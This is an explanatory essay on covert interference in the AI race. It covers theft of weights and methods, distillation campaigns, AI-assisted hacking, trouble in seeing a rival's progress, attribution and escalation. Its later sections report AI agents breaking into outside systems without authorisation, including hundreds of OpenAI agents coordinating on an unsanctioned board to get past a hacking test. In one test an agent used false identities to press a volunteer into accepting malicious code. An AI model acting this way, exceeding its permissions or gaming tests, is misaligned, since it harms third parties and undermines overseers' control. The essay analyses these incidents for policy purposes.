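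Weights are awkward to steal because they are so large. Copying out the 4 terabytes of a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 11 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or 46 days if the developer capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second. A new training method might fit on a few pages, so an intruder who came to do damage is more likely to leave with methods than with a complete model. In testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) includes algorithms and unwritten know-how among the things China may want to steal. Methods may also be worth more in the long run, because a stolen model soon falls behind, while the thief can use a good method again to improve the next model.

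Spying and sabotage can conflict, however. Suppose secret access to a rival's research saves a country two months of work every year, and using that access for sabotage would delay the rival by two months but expose the intruder. Sabotage would be worthwhile only if the country expected to lose its access within a year, or if the rival was about to achieve something dangerous. A government that reasons this way will keep stealing research for as long as it can and delay sabotage until late.

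### Who moves up when the leader slows

The further behind the others are, the more ground the leader can lose and still be ahead. The table gives recent estimates of this gap for the best open-weight models, most of which come from Chinese developers.

| What the tests measured | Lag behind the best closed models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
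| Computer security, combined index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Computer security, separate tasks | 4 months | UK AISI, 2026 |
| Computer security, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months | UK AISI, 2026 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

The figures from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models lagged the frontier on computer security by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at these tasks than the strongest closed American models.

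The lag in general capability may be more than four months. Epoch AI compares the gap in scores to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that are harder for developers to prepare for. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

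If an American leader is delayed, the company that overtakes it will often be American too. In the index scores Epoch AI published in late May 2026, the best listed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of each other, too close to rank reliably. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was another 3.5 points behind Meta's model.

Suppose the leading American developer would reach some capability in January, a second American developer in March and the leading Chinese open-weight developer in May. A saboteur who delays only the leader by six months moves it from first to third. If the saboteur delays both American developers by six months, the Chinese developer comes first, in May, and publishes its model for anyone to download.

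If the Chinese model lagged by seven months instead of four, it would arrive in August. The American leader, delayed until July, would still be first, but its lead would shrink from seven months to one. A narrower lead may or may not be safer overall.

The new leader may well be less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open-weight developers have not kept up on safety, and UK AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of their models. Once others have downloaded a model, its developer also can't see what they do with it or withdraw it to correct a mistake.

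But the leading developer is not always the most careful one. OpenAI was at the front of the field when its agents attacked Hugging Face, which then used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. A Chinese developer that took the lead might also stop publishing its best weights, since publishing them would give away its advantage.

### Copying through public interfaces

The example assumes that each developer works independently, but followers also learn from the leader's products. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling Claude and GPT models without permission, by opening false accounts and asking millions of questions.

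In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said it linked each campaign to a particular company through technical traces such as internet addresses. It later accused seven companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts for five of them.

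| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged later |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a similar campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Press reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek also copied GPT-6 Astra are based largely on anonymous sources, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Several US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies in an 8 September advisory.

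Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not respond to the state-run Global Times when Anthropic's accusation against it became public in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

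Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic sells the product it says others copied, and it supports the chip controls that the accusations help to justify. But there is independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Distillation isn't illegal, according to the article.

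It is also unclear how much the copying helps. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges measures how much text a company collected, but not how many months of work it saved. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

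Moonshot's Kimi K3 may illustrate that limit. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) found that in July it typically matched or trailed the best American models on the usual tests, though he noticed some brittleness. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the frontier at computer security. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, since a model trained on another model's answers may learn some skills better than others.

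Distillation doesn't slow the company whose model is copied, so it isn't sabotage, but it changes the effect of sabotage. A follower that relies on the leader's models will slow down when the leader does. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If half of the Chinese developer's progress in the example depends on American models, a six-month delay to both American developers delays it by about three months. It then arrives in August instead of May, after the American leader.

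Developers can also make copying harder. Anthropic says new defences have cut copying by 90% to 99%, but it expects a permanent contest with copiers and has not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to evade the defences (CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*). IBTimes UK says the tighter defences reportedly pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI.

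### Tools that escape

An attacker who uses malware risks giving the target a copy of it. The code can also leak before anyone uses it, or long after. The 2017 leak of NSA tools that first revealed the name fast16 also contained EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. The NSA had known about the underlying flaw for years and had kept it secret in order to exploit it.

In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw exploited by EternalBlue, an American hacking tool. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry malware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya combined EternalBlue with other methods to spread from Ukraine around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military, and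 American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. Within three months of the leak, two of America's adversaries had used the tool. Many victims could have avoided the damage by installing Microsoft's fix, which was available before either attack.

Some tools are harder to reuse than others. Most thieves would have had little use for fast16, which affected only simulations of nuclear weapons, whereas EternalBlue worked on ordinary office computers all over the world. Code written to spoil one AI developer's training system might be useless elsewhere, but a way into widely used software, such as the Brotli flaw that OpenAI's agents found, would work against many developers. A government that keeps such a flaw secret for sabotage therefore leaves its own country's companies exposed to it.

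Attackers may now be able to make such a tool without a leak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The usual advice after WannaCry, to install fixes promptly, doesn't help people who have not yet received them.

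An AI model can be an attack tool. If a state steals a model that is good at hacking and then loses control of the copy, nobody can recall it. Hacking skills may also spread without a break-in. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used distillation to copy computer security skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. According to CNN Chile, American government testers later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at computer security, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass.

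### More people able to break in

Until recently, a covert operation against a well-defended target needed a team of experts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how much of that work AI can do alone. AISI gives a model computer security tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, which is less than threefold a year.

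Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. The institute also runs simulated attacks on small corporate networks. One has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

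These networks were much easier targets than a frontier developer's, because the simulated attacker started inside and nobody was defending them. The testers also had only six tasks longer than eight hours, so they are unsure how well the best models would do on tasks that long.

The number of possible attackers depends as much on a model's price as on its score. A long attempt at one of these simulations cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, then between August and November 2026 one would match the closed models that UK AISI tested in April. The institute doesn't offer its measured lag as a forecast, and the jump in April was unusually large.

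In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found secret information that was already public. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

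This was espionage by a state that already had skilled hackers, so it is better evidence that AI saves experts' time than that it turns beginners into experts. Saving time could still increase interference, because the same team can attack more targets. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, a team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, though the need to choose targets and stay hidden would probably keep the number lower.

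Companies, activists and smaller states are likely to find the leading developers hard to break into, because those developers can use the best models for defence before anyone else has them. The leading developers' suppliers and smaller competitors are easier targets. AI agents may also carry out attacks that no human instigated. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

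### Theft as a steadying force

Some analysts think theft could make rivals less likely to attack each other, since they fear a decisive strategic advantage only if one side can get far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney adds that if the trailing side can keep stealing weights well into a period of rapid AI-driven research, neither side may ever gain a large lead, so neither would need to attack.

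A country that obtained each new American model a month after its completion would never be more than about a month behind in the models it could use, whatever the state of its own research. At the current pace of AI progress, its government might then see little reason to risk a war over a data centre.

A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who evidently worked on *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts that theft narrows the gap and counts it as a kind of sabotage. But the commenter adds that a short lag can become a large difference in capability if progress speeds up. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, a thief one month behind would be missing ten months of progress at today's pace.

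Delaney also objects that China may have too little compute to compete even with the same models. If the leader ran the 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a country with a tenth of the compute could run only 1,000 after stealing the weights. The stolen model could design weapons or hack as well as the leader's, which might be enough for defence, but the country would improve its models more slowly and would have to keep stealing to stay level.

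A thief can't count on being able to keep stealing the leader's models. If the leader discovers a theft and tightens security, the thief loses its source of new models and the gap between them starts to grow again. A government that had felt safe because it could copy its rival's work would then have a reason to turn to sabotage, just as its rival became harder to infiltrate.

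## Seeing a rival's progress and knowing who interfered

A government that loses its secret access to a rival's laboratory also loses its best evidence of the rival's progress. It then has to judge from outside whether a project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. When one of the rival's own systems fails, the rival has to judge whether someone sabotaged it.

### Why progress is hard to see

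MAIM works only if the United States and China can track each other's AI development. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to expect that they can't do so reliably.

Outsiders mostly watch chips, data centres and total compute, because they can count them. Arnold thinks these may be poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning from less data could matter as much. His example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for much less money than American developers spent on their leading models, and credited this partly to better algorithms. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. The publication inferred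 that American intelligence agencies had given no proper warning.

That inference is plausible but not certain, since outsiders don't know what the agencies told officials in secret. The surprise did little strategic harm, because R1 gave China no decisive lead. But if the agencies missed the progress of DeepSeek, which publishes its work and let anyone download R1, they could more easily miss a project that a government is trying to hide.

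Arnold also doubts that spies can keep up with sudden progress. If AI research sped up tenfold, a report that took three months to prepare would miss as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

Development is also scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. Each additional laboratory gives an intelligence agency another chance to miss something or raise a false alarm. If an agency watches 12 developers and has a 5% chance each year of wrongly deciding that a given one is close to a breakthrough, its chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46% a year, assuming its mistakes are independent. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly and Chinese ones work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens freely.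 However, American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish.

The last difficulty Arnold raises is that spying can itself provoke the target. A developer that finds an intruder can't tell whether the intruder only meant to watch, since the same access also allows theft and sabotage. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage has reason to spread false information that understates its progress. A rival that detects this deception may also stop believing the state's honest reassurances.

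### Acting on a false alarm or missing a real one

Arnold describes two errors the United States could make. In a false positive, it sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead, and sabotages what is only a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

A government that fears domination more than it fears a needless attack will tolerate many false positives. Let p be the probability that the rival's project would lead to domination, D the harm domination would do, C the cost of attacking, including retaliation, and s the probability that the attack prevents the outcome. Attacking looks worthwhile if p·s·D is greater than C, or

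p > C / (s·D)

If domination would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and the attack is sure to work, the threshold is 5%. A government that attacked at 5% confidence would be wrong 19 times out of 20. If the attack has a 25% chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%. Covert interference seems to delay AI projects by weeks or months more often than years, so the chance of success is probably low, and a government that calculates carefully should need strong evidence before attacking, but a frightened one might overestimate what sabotage can do.

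The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. A government that thinks it has a year can keep looking, since better evidence may arrive next month. Arnold worries that sudden progress may lead a government to believe it has no time left to wait.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that governments would spy on each other and prepare attacks even without MAIM. They add that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. To reduce mistakes, they want states to discuss their red lines, verify the location of chips and eventually let AI systems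 help inspect data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty. But Arnold objects that the uncertainty makes threats of sabotage an unreliable way to prevent a catastrophe, which could be true even if every alternative has the same problem. Most of the remedies also require coordination. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and they expect the fear of sabotage to push states towards the more stable forms. Until states adopt those, rivals have to rely on the kind of evidence Arnold distrusts. He also points out that some of the proposed inspection tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

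### Telling sabotage from an accident

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. But the target still has to decide how to respond, and if it mistakes an accident for sabotage, it may retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

Suppose one failure in 1,000 is sabotage. Investigators look for a warning sign, such as an unexplained change to a file, which appears in 90% of sabotage and 5% of ordinary faults. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a failure with this sign is sabotage is

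(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.018

The sign therefore raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 2%. Out of 100,000 failures, 100 would be sabotage, and 90 of those would show the sign, but 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary faults would show it too. On Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, where something fails every 18 minutes, the sign would appear in about four ordinary faults a day. Meta's engineers sometimes needed several days to trace one silent fault, so they could hardly investigate every fault that showed the sign.

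Additional evidence quickly makes it easier to judge whether sabotage occurred. The table shows the probability of sabotage after one, two or three equally strong signs, for three starting assumptions.

| Assumed share of failures that are sabotage | One sign | Two signs | Three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 24% | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |

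These figures assume that the signs are independent, and often they won't be. One botched software update could both change a file and switch off an alarm. The figures also depend heavily on the share of incidents assumed to be sabotage at the start. Given the same single sign, two analysts who assume different shares can disagree, one thinking sabotage unlikely and the other thinking it probable. Nobody can say which share is right, because investigators record undiscovered sabotage as an accident. In a crisis, officials will tend to assume a higher share, with some justification, since a rival then has more reason to interfere.

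A saboteur can also learn which signs investigators look for and avoid leaving them. If only 10% of sabotage showed the sign, finding it would raise the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to 0.2%.

American officials had to make this kind of judgement in November 2026, after technology failures on four weekdays in a row. The outages forced airlines to stop departures nationwide and also affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). Based on what the government knew so far, he ruled out a coordinated or state-sponsored attack.

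Investigators soon had a likely cause for the halt to flights. *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes preliminary findings that a contractor was installing a router in Arkansas when excess network traffic disrupted 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres. The United States had stopped all flights only once before since September 2001, in 2023. That stoppage also raised fears of a cyberattack, but contract workers had deleted important files by mistake (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*).

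The government's public explanations were less clear. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack, because nobody had claimed one and officials saw no suspicious network traffic. The lack of a claim is weak evidence, since a covert attacker would not make one. In the same interview, he repeated an unnamed technology industry source's theory that AI had caused the outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). A fault in an AI project would probably be harder to explain than the halt to flights, because everyone could see that failure at once and investigators knew which equipment the contractor had been installing.

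### Working out who was responsible

Proof of an intrusion doesn't identify the intruder. Investigators compare the intruder's tools, habits and language with those of known groups, but attackers can imitate another group. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, expects AI to make such false flags easier, because they used to require considerable expertise (IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*). Others in the same article say AI also helps defenders find patterns in an attack. Saunders's reasoning is sound, although security companies profit from worry about attacks. If a clue appears in 80% of one state's operations and 4% of everyone else's, finding it multiplies the odds that the state is responsible by 20. If imitation raises the 4% to 40%, finding the clue only doubles those odds.

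Attackers who use a company's AI model over the internet leave records with that company. Anthropic traced the espionage campaign of 2025 after detecting misuse of its products, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that the North Korean group Kimsuky had installed its models locally, where no outside company could read the group's instructions.

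### Intrusions that no government ordered

Until 2026, the victim of a skilled intrusion could usually assume that a person had chosen to target it. Then several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and chooses its own steps. The table lists the best-documented cases.

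| Developer of the agents | System they entered | Time of intrusion | How the victim learned of it | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic began notifying them on 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
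| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected it | Hugging Face, 16 July |

Meta and Google had made similar disclosures by late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). In October, Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reported that OpenAI said its agents had affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems.

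Victims often didn't notice the intrusions. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations were unaware of them until Anthropic made contact, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic hadn't noticed either until it began to review its tests on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It had identified all three cases by the next day, and could probably have found the earliest ones months sooner if it had looked.

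In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a portal holding statistics on the public health system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI then took another four weeks to email the agency responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable and ordered an urgent review. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that the government's systems failed to detect the intrusion.

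Hugging Face quickly detected its intruder and could tell that it was an AI agent, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that it didn't know which model the agent used. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated (Computer Weekly). The guess was correct, but an intelligence service's agent might have looked equally sophisticated if it used a frontier model.

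OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause of the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had itself been slow to realise this. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, and discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

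In early July 2026, attackers with suspected links to China used AI agents in twelve waves of intrusions into Taiwanese government systems, according to Il Foglio. Taiwan confirmed the intrusion in mid-August but did not name a culprit. So within a few weeks, AI agents carried out one serious intrusion for a suspected state attacker and another that nobody had ordered.

Such accidents could be dangerous between rivals. Suppose that in June OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese AI developer's systems instead of an Australian statistics portal. China might have traced the intrusion to an American company almost 12 weeks before receiving any explanation. If China had asked OpenAI about it in July, OpenAI might have denied it in good faith, and China would then have had evidence of an intrusion and a denial that looked like a lie.

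A government caught interfering with a rival's project could now blame an escaped agent, because the accidents in 2026 made that story believable. The victim might need the developer's internal records to disprove it.

### What inspections and incident reports could settle

Outside reviewers with access to those records can learn a lot about an attack's scale and motive. METR and Redwood Research studied the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents had taken part, whereas earlier accounts suggested one or two. About 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, trying to work out how to get past a test of hacking ability. Evidence of that motive matters more than the number of agents to a victim deciding whether to retaliate, because it suggests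 the attack wasn't deliberate.

But OpenAI set the limits of the review, asking METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a report published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed warning signs weeks earlier (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). A rival government would also have little reason to trust reviewers invited by the suspected company. It would want to send its own inspectors, or at least help choose the inspectors and the records they see.

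Criminal investigations may not help much. The Los Angeles Times reports that some legal experts expect prosecutors to struggle, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to break into other networks. The director of the FBI suggested that the bureau would concentrate on models built to commit crimes.

Inspection could also reduce mistakes about a rival's progress. An inspector inside a data centre might confirm that a suspicious stockpile of chips serves ordinary cloud customers, which would prevent the false positive in Arnold's example. A new algorithm would be much harder for inspectors to find, because researchers could develop it on a modest number of machines elsewhere.

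Regular incident reports would also help by showing how common accidents are. In October 2026, three American agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices that define "control incidents" as significant actions that highly capable agents take beyond their limits without direction from an operator or an adversary. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, argues that countries should share reports of such incidents and near misses in a common format. Each report would record the agent's task, the limit it broke, the evidence, the effects and how people contained the incident.

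As an example of what such reports might contain, the article cites July tests in which the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs (8%). One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, which could easily have looked like the work of a foreign intelligence service. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 8% is not the rate for ordinary products. But if many developers reported their incidents, investigators could estimate how often escaped agents are responsible for intrusions instead of starting from an invented figure. If a government knew that escaped agents caused half of all skilled intrusions, it would have good reason to wait before blaming a rival.

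A report can't prove that an intrusion was an accident, because a state can file a false report. A rival might also distrust a definition that the NSA, an intelligence agency, helped to write. A report is more convincing if it arrives before the victim complains, since a developer that volunteers embarrassing information is less likely to have invented it as an excuse.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its warning to an Australian inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. A direct line between governments, like the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September, could cut those nine days to hours, but it could not have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done.

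## When covert interference leads to open conflict

Most covert operations do not start wars, even when the target learns who was behind them. Iran did not use military force against the United States or Israel over Stuxnet, and the United States responded to the NotPetya malware with sanctions. But a target that discovers sabotage may retaliate harder than the attacker expected, and an attacker whose sabotage has failed may resort to missile strikes.

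### The escalation ladder

Strategists have compared rising hostility to a ladder since the Cold War. The table lists the five rungs of Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder for AI and adds what the target can usually tell at each rung.

| Rung | Example | What the target can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | An intelligence service copies a laboratory's messages | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts training data | Perhaps that something is wrong, but not why |
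| Overt cyberattack | Hackers openly disable a data centre | That someone attacked it, and often who |
| Physical strikes on data centres | Missiles destroy a computing cluster | Who attacked and what it has lost |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Who attacked and what it has lost |

The step from covert sabotage to an overt cyberattack probably matters most. Once an attack is public, the target's voters and allies expect a response, and a government that does nothing looks weak.

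The two sides may also disagree about how far the conflict has escalated, both because spying and sabotage can look alike and because the two sides may view the same kind of target differently. American officials might see corrupted data at a private company as a commercial nuisance, while Beijing might see the same thing at a Chinese company as an attack on a national project.

States can skip rungs on the escalation ladder. A war over something else can turn data centres into targets at once, as happened in the Gulf in 2026. Higher rungs also don't always do more harm to an AI project, since a hidden fault that wastes months of work sets a project back more than an open cyberattack that disables a site for a day.

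### The reasoning behind a preventive attack

A preventive attack appeals to a government that expects its position to get worse. A rival on the verge of a decisive advantage can promise to use it with restraint, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards. Political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell call this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even when both sides would prefer a deal, because the weakening side doesn't trust any deal to last.

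In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash consider how far this applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. The leading state could therefore attack too. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which sorts preventive actions into types, also raises the question of what a country that already has AGI would do if others challenged its lead.

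In its simplest form, the reasoning is that a state acts if

Δp · S > q · C

Here Δp is how much the act lowers the state's risk of being dominated, S is how bad domination would be, q is the chance that the act leads to open conflict, and C is how bad that conflict would be.

Suppose a government rates domination by its rival as a loss of 100, and thinks an act of sabotage would lower the risk of domination by 5 percentage points. The act then reduces its expected loss by 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the government rates open conflict as a loss of 200, it will go ahead only if the chance of the act causing open conflict is below 2.5%, because 0.025 × 200 = 5.

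No intelligence agency can tell a 2% risk of war from a 3% risk. There are no known cases of one nuclear power sabotaging another's leading AI project. Even if there were 50 closely comparable cases, and one had led to war, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.05% to 11%. The expected harm from the act would then be between 0.1 and 21.

The other numbers are also uncertain. A few weeks' delay would probably lower the risk of domination by much less than 5 points, unless the two countries were almost level. If it lowered the risk by 1 point, the benefit would be 1, and the expected harm from a 2% chance of war would be four times as large. The calculation also leaves out retaliation short of war. If the rival was certain to respond with sabotage that did a harm of 1, the interference would only break even in the favourable case.

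The stake, S, depends heavily on what leaders believe AI can do. Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep key systems off networks. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, domination would be less complete than many people fear and S would be smaller.

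But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that leaders act on their own expectations, which may be wrong. Miles Brundage adds that a government convinced its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines whether the race makes war more likely. Jack Clark's answer in Import AI is yes, provided people believe in powerful AI. Briefing politicians on how much AI could change may therefore help them prepare for it, but it also gives them more reason to attack.

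The volume's contributors disagree about whether a slower race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. In terms of the inequality, she worries that governments will misjudge Δp and S for years. Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents and conflict, because competitors neglect safety and security. He worries that governments will have to estimate Δp and S in a hurry.

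Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. Defences such as hardened buildings and hidden sites make an attack less likely to work, which lowers Δp. Threats of retaliation increase the harm an attacker expects to suffer. Reassurance, such as openness about a project or an offer to share technology, makes a rival's success less frightening, which lowers S. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the American AI industry more resilient, partly because this would discourage attacks without disrupting the industry's progress.

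States have both attacked a rival's nuclear program and held back. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it could operate. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, although some Americans urged it to.

### How secrecy can limit escalation

The political scientist Austin Carson has argued that secrecy can keep a conflict small when both governments know what is happening and neither says so. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. American officials knew, but kept quiet because publicity might have forced them to widen the war. Both sides could go on pretending they weren't fighting each other, while seeing that the other was holding back.

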